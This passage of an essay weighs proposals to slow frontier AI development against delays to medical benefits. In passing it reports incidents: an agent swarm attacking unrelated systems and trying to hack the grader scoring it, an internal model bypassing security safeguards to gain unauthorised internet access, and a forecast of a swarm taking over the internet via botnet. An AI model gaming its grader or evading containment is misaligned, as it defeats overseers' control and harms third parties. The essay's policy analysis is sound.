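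These possibilities weaken the case for delay but don't necessarily defeat it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a one-year pause has a 60% chance of lowering it by 2 percentage points, a 30% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of raising it by 2 points. The average cut is 1 point, which is more than the 0.68 needed. If the chance of success falls to 40% and the chance of backfiring rises to 20%, the average cut is only 0.4 points. The pause then leads to more deaths than it prevents if AI would have prevented every death, but it is still worthwhile if AI would have prevented a tenth of them.

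## Proposals to slow capability research while keeping medical benefits

How much a slowdown would delay cures depends on whether it restricts doctors' and patients' use of existing models, scientists' use of AI in medical research, or only AI labs' work on stronger AI. Most proposals from 2026 target the work on stronger AI. Some would still temporarily keep new models from hospitals and laboratories, and one would give medical users far more computing power than they have today.

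### The open letter and the incidents behind it

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request concerned AI development, so hospitals and drug companies could keep using the models they already have.

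The signatures show that the worry extends well beyond the labs' critics. They are weaker evidence of what the signers would give up, because a person can sign such a letter and keep working on the next model.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him to call for a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

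In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, without being asked to. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

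The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a high score in ways their developers did not intend. The forecast of damage is Amodei's guess, and it assumes that agents become much more capable without becoming better behaved. A drug company that uses a finished model to rank compounds adds little to either of his worries, so he can consistently want slower AI development and faster medical research.

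### Amodei's plans

Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with much the same access as its employees. They would check that the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. A notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI. Evaluators don't slow research themselves, but without them outsiders would have to take a lab's word that it had slowed.

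Amodei also wants frontier labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China. In November he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

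Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

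The speed limit depends on how much automation is acceptable. Labs have used AI for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other extreme. To draw a line between them, he proposes that labs wait perhaps 60–90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

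If the waiting period were the only restriction, a biologist could use the new model from its first day. But the risk assessments and tests could delay medical use, because a model that helps with vaccines may also help with weapons.

### What Anthropic has agreed to do alone

Anthropic has adopted three measures without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

| Measure | Terms | Effect on medicine | Effect on stronger AI |
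|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, no use of it in research to make future models more capable | None | Researchers work without the newest model for two weeks |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation starts in January 2027 at the earliest, at least six weeks late | Better models may arrive later | Holds back the whole next generation |
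| Release pause | No general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve | Most users have to wait for better models | Little, because work inside the lab can continue |

The company is using the training delay to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that he will extend it if progress by January isn't good enough.

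Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 others are now following. They make up only about 2% of the company's 5,300 employees, but they include several senior leaders of capability work. This is the clearest recent case of a frontier lab moving people to safety work.

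The release pause affects medical users most directly. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic wants safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause is conditional and has no announced end date, and Constantin reports that it has already delayed some launches. Doctors and scientists can still use the models already on sale.

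机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on general sale. A release pause can therefore widen the gap between the models a lab's own researchers use and those a hospital can buy. If the pause covers only general release, Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted scientists.

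### Whether 14 days is enough

The 14-day rule lets most capability research continue. Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model, run experiments, collect data and prepare the next training run, with as much compute as before. They lose only the new model's advantage over the previous one, for two weeks.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should automate AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The table gives the progress a lab would lose under this wait and others, assuming it trains a new model every 60 days and each one lets researchers work 10% faster than the last.

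| Wait before using a new model for capability research | Progress lost | Days lost in every 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 1.3 |
| 60 days | 9% | 5.5 |
| 90 days | 13% | 7.9 |
| 9 months | 35% | 21 |

The figures are invented, and the wait would slow the lab more if each model were a bigger improvement on the last. For example, if each new model doubled researchers' pace, the lab would lose seven days in every 60 to a 14-day wait.

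Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI from taking control. Six waits would then add 84 days. He acknowledges that this overstates the delay, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In the 60-day example, six waits would add about eight days.

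Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the details in November, he changed his estimate of the offered speed to 85 km/h.

The best reply is that, apart from any delay, the two weeks give testers a chance to find faults in a model before it works on its successor, where a hidden fault could do the most damage. The rule also makes Anthropic practise separating capability research from other work, which any lab would have to do under a 60–90-day law. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step, and says the wait may get longer.

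Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued against pausing alone, because a much longer wait at one company might only change which company leads. Anthropic said a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a lab that quietly continued could take the lead.

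Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do, and he wants the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. His conclusion depends on a very high estimate of the danger, but his criticism of the 14-day wait does not. The rule is sensible as a trial but does almost nothing to slow capability research, and Anthropic does not appear to have said when or on what evidence it would lengthen the wait.

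### Limits based on pretraining loss

A shared limit needs a measure of how advanced a model is. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each word, or part of a word, that actually followed. Over N such predictions,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

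and perplexity, which expresses the same information on a different scale, is e^loss. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is about 2.08. A better model that gives each correct word one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39.

Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Unlike a waiting period, the limit would stay in place until the safety work was done. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a proposal for the whole industry. Altman endorsed the proposal. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

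Loss has remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks have become too easy, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also reflects improvements in methods, which a limit on training compute would miss. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan's December reply to Pachocki argues that loss makes a poor limit by itself because it doesn't measure what a model learns later, from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit set between their two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

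A lab could also easily report a worse loss without making its model any weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's main point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a loss limit set in 2023 could have left much of it unrestricted. The post also notes that labs divide text into pieces differently and train on different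 data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of unseen text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this distorted the shape of the curve.

Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These indicators cover the dangers better than loss does, but they are harder to measure. He thinks labs could combine them with Amodei's waiting period.

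A loss limit would not restrict medical use of existing models, and it would have little effect on a small model that learns only from protein sequences. A lab could also keep using reinforcement learning to improve a general model's drug-discovery skills. But it could train the model on AI research in the same way, so the limit would protect medical progress partly by allowing training that could also lead to self-improvement.

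### OpenAI's pauses and current rules

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

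*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI then changed the way it trains its models. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release.

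The pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. They applied to training, so people could keep using ChatGPT for health questions. The new rules will probably have a longer effect because they apply to every frontier model. They control how OpenAI builds and releases models but don't limit how fast capabilities may advance. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, with those limits changing over time.

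### Moving compute from research to customers

Dean and Larsen propose slowing capability research by limiting its share of a lab's compute. They illustrate the proposal by comparing a lab that has such a limit with one that doesn't.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer conversations used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
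| Everything else, such as safeguard classifiers, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The lab would publish its audited totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by including the figures in the company's financial disclosures.

Capability researchers in this example keep about 30% of their compute. If labour stayed the same, their pace would fall to about 58% of its previous level under Greenblatt's formula. A better model that would have taken 12 months to develop would take about 20.5 months. The real delay would probably be longer, because AI agents now do some of the labour and also need compute.

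A fixed limit on the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research becomes less restrictive as the lab grows. If a lab used 66 of its 100 units of compute for capability research before a 20% limit, and then tripled its total, the limit would allow 60 units. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount of compute.

Under the scheme, medical users would get more use of current AI models but wait longer for better ones. The compute for serving customers rises about 2.7 times. If medical users keep their share of it, a hospital could run an assistant during more appointments and a scientist could give an agent much longer tasks. Prices would probably fall, since the lab has already paid for the chips and needs customers to use them. Lower prices would help clinics and small university laboratories most, because cost limits them more than it limits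 a large drug company.

The extra compute would soon exceed what biologists could use. At an AI lab with 100,000 chips, customers would gain 32,000. In one day, those chips could supply enough chip time for about 300 protein-binder targets, at the maximum Anthropic allowed Claude per target. Biology laboratories could not make and test designs that quickly, and much of the new capacity would go to programmers instead. More chips also would not help a virologist whose questions a classifier blocks.

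Most of a lab's own drug-design runs would probably fall outside the 20%, but training a general model on biology would have to compete with other capability research for a share of it.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter split. A lab would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Safety would get a far larger share than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported. The lab's own drug programme would have to share the remaining 5% with capability research and everything else, but an outside drug company would still have plenty of compute as a customer.

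The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which regulators could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Medical users could then have more access to AI than before, even if capability research stopped completely. The requirement would also stop safety research that needs the companies' chips, so it makes sense only as a stopgap.

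Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would judge how dangerous each company's work is, and a company could advance whenever it made a strong case that doing so was safe. This would suit medicine because a useful and safe model would face no fixed delay. But assessors can't yet measure such risks reliably, and the example limit of 1% existential risk per month is alarmingly high, since a company that stayed at it for a year would expose everyone to about an 11% risk.

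### The case against pacing

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If US labs stop and Chinese labs continue, the world gets the same dangerous systems a little later, from developers that US regulators can't control.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, and could steal American methods, so weaker US models would give them less to copy. America would therefore lose less of its lead, but a Chinese lab could still make progress of its own.

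The length of the slowdown matters more. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that very small risks would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Competition with China is a much stronger objection to a long pause by the United States alone than to a six-week training delay.

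A company that slows down can also fall behind its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. A rival that gains ground this way may win the customers whose fees would have paid for medical and safety research.

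Investors did not seem worried by the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market next opened. The rise is only weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption spread over the same weekend. Nolan reports that the company has not confirmed the rumours and that some experts doubt them.

A joint slowdown would put each company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to wait too. It could also protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic's stake in the outcome is a good reason to have a public body set the limits, but a self-interested proposal can still make people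 safer.

The objection that slowing AI would delay cures is strongest against rules that withhold finished models. If every medicine that depended on a new model arrived six weeks later, some patients would die waiting, even though six weeks is only about 1% of a typical 12-year drug development programme. Whether such a delay is ethical depends on whether it makes a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. The medical harm from limiting capability research is less certain, because nobody knows how useful the postponed model would have been, and better access to existing models could make up for part of the loss.

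Anthropic's open-ended release pause could harm patients more than its 14-day rule, even though the pause slows self-improvement less. The company could reduce that harm by giving vetted medical researchers its newest model before the general release. Small laboratories and clinics would then probably be the last to get it.
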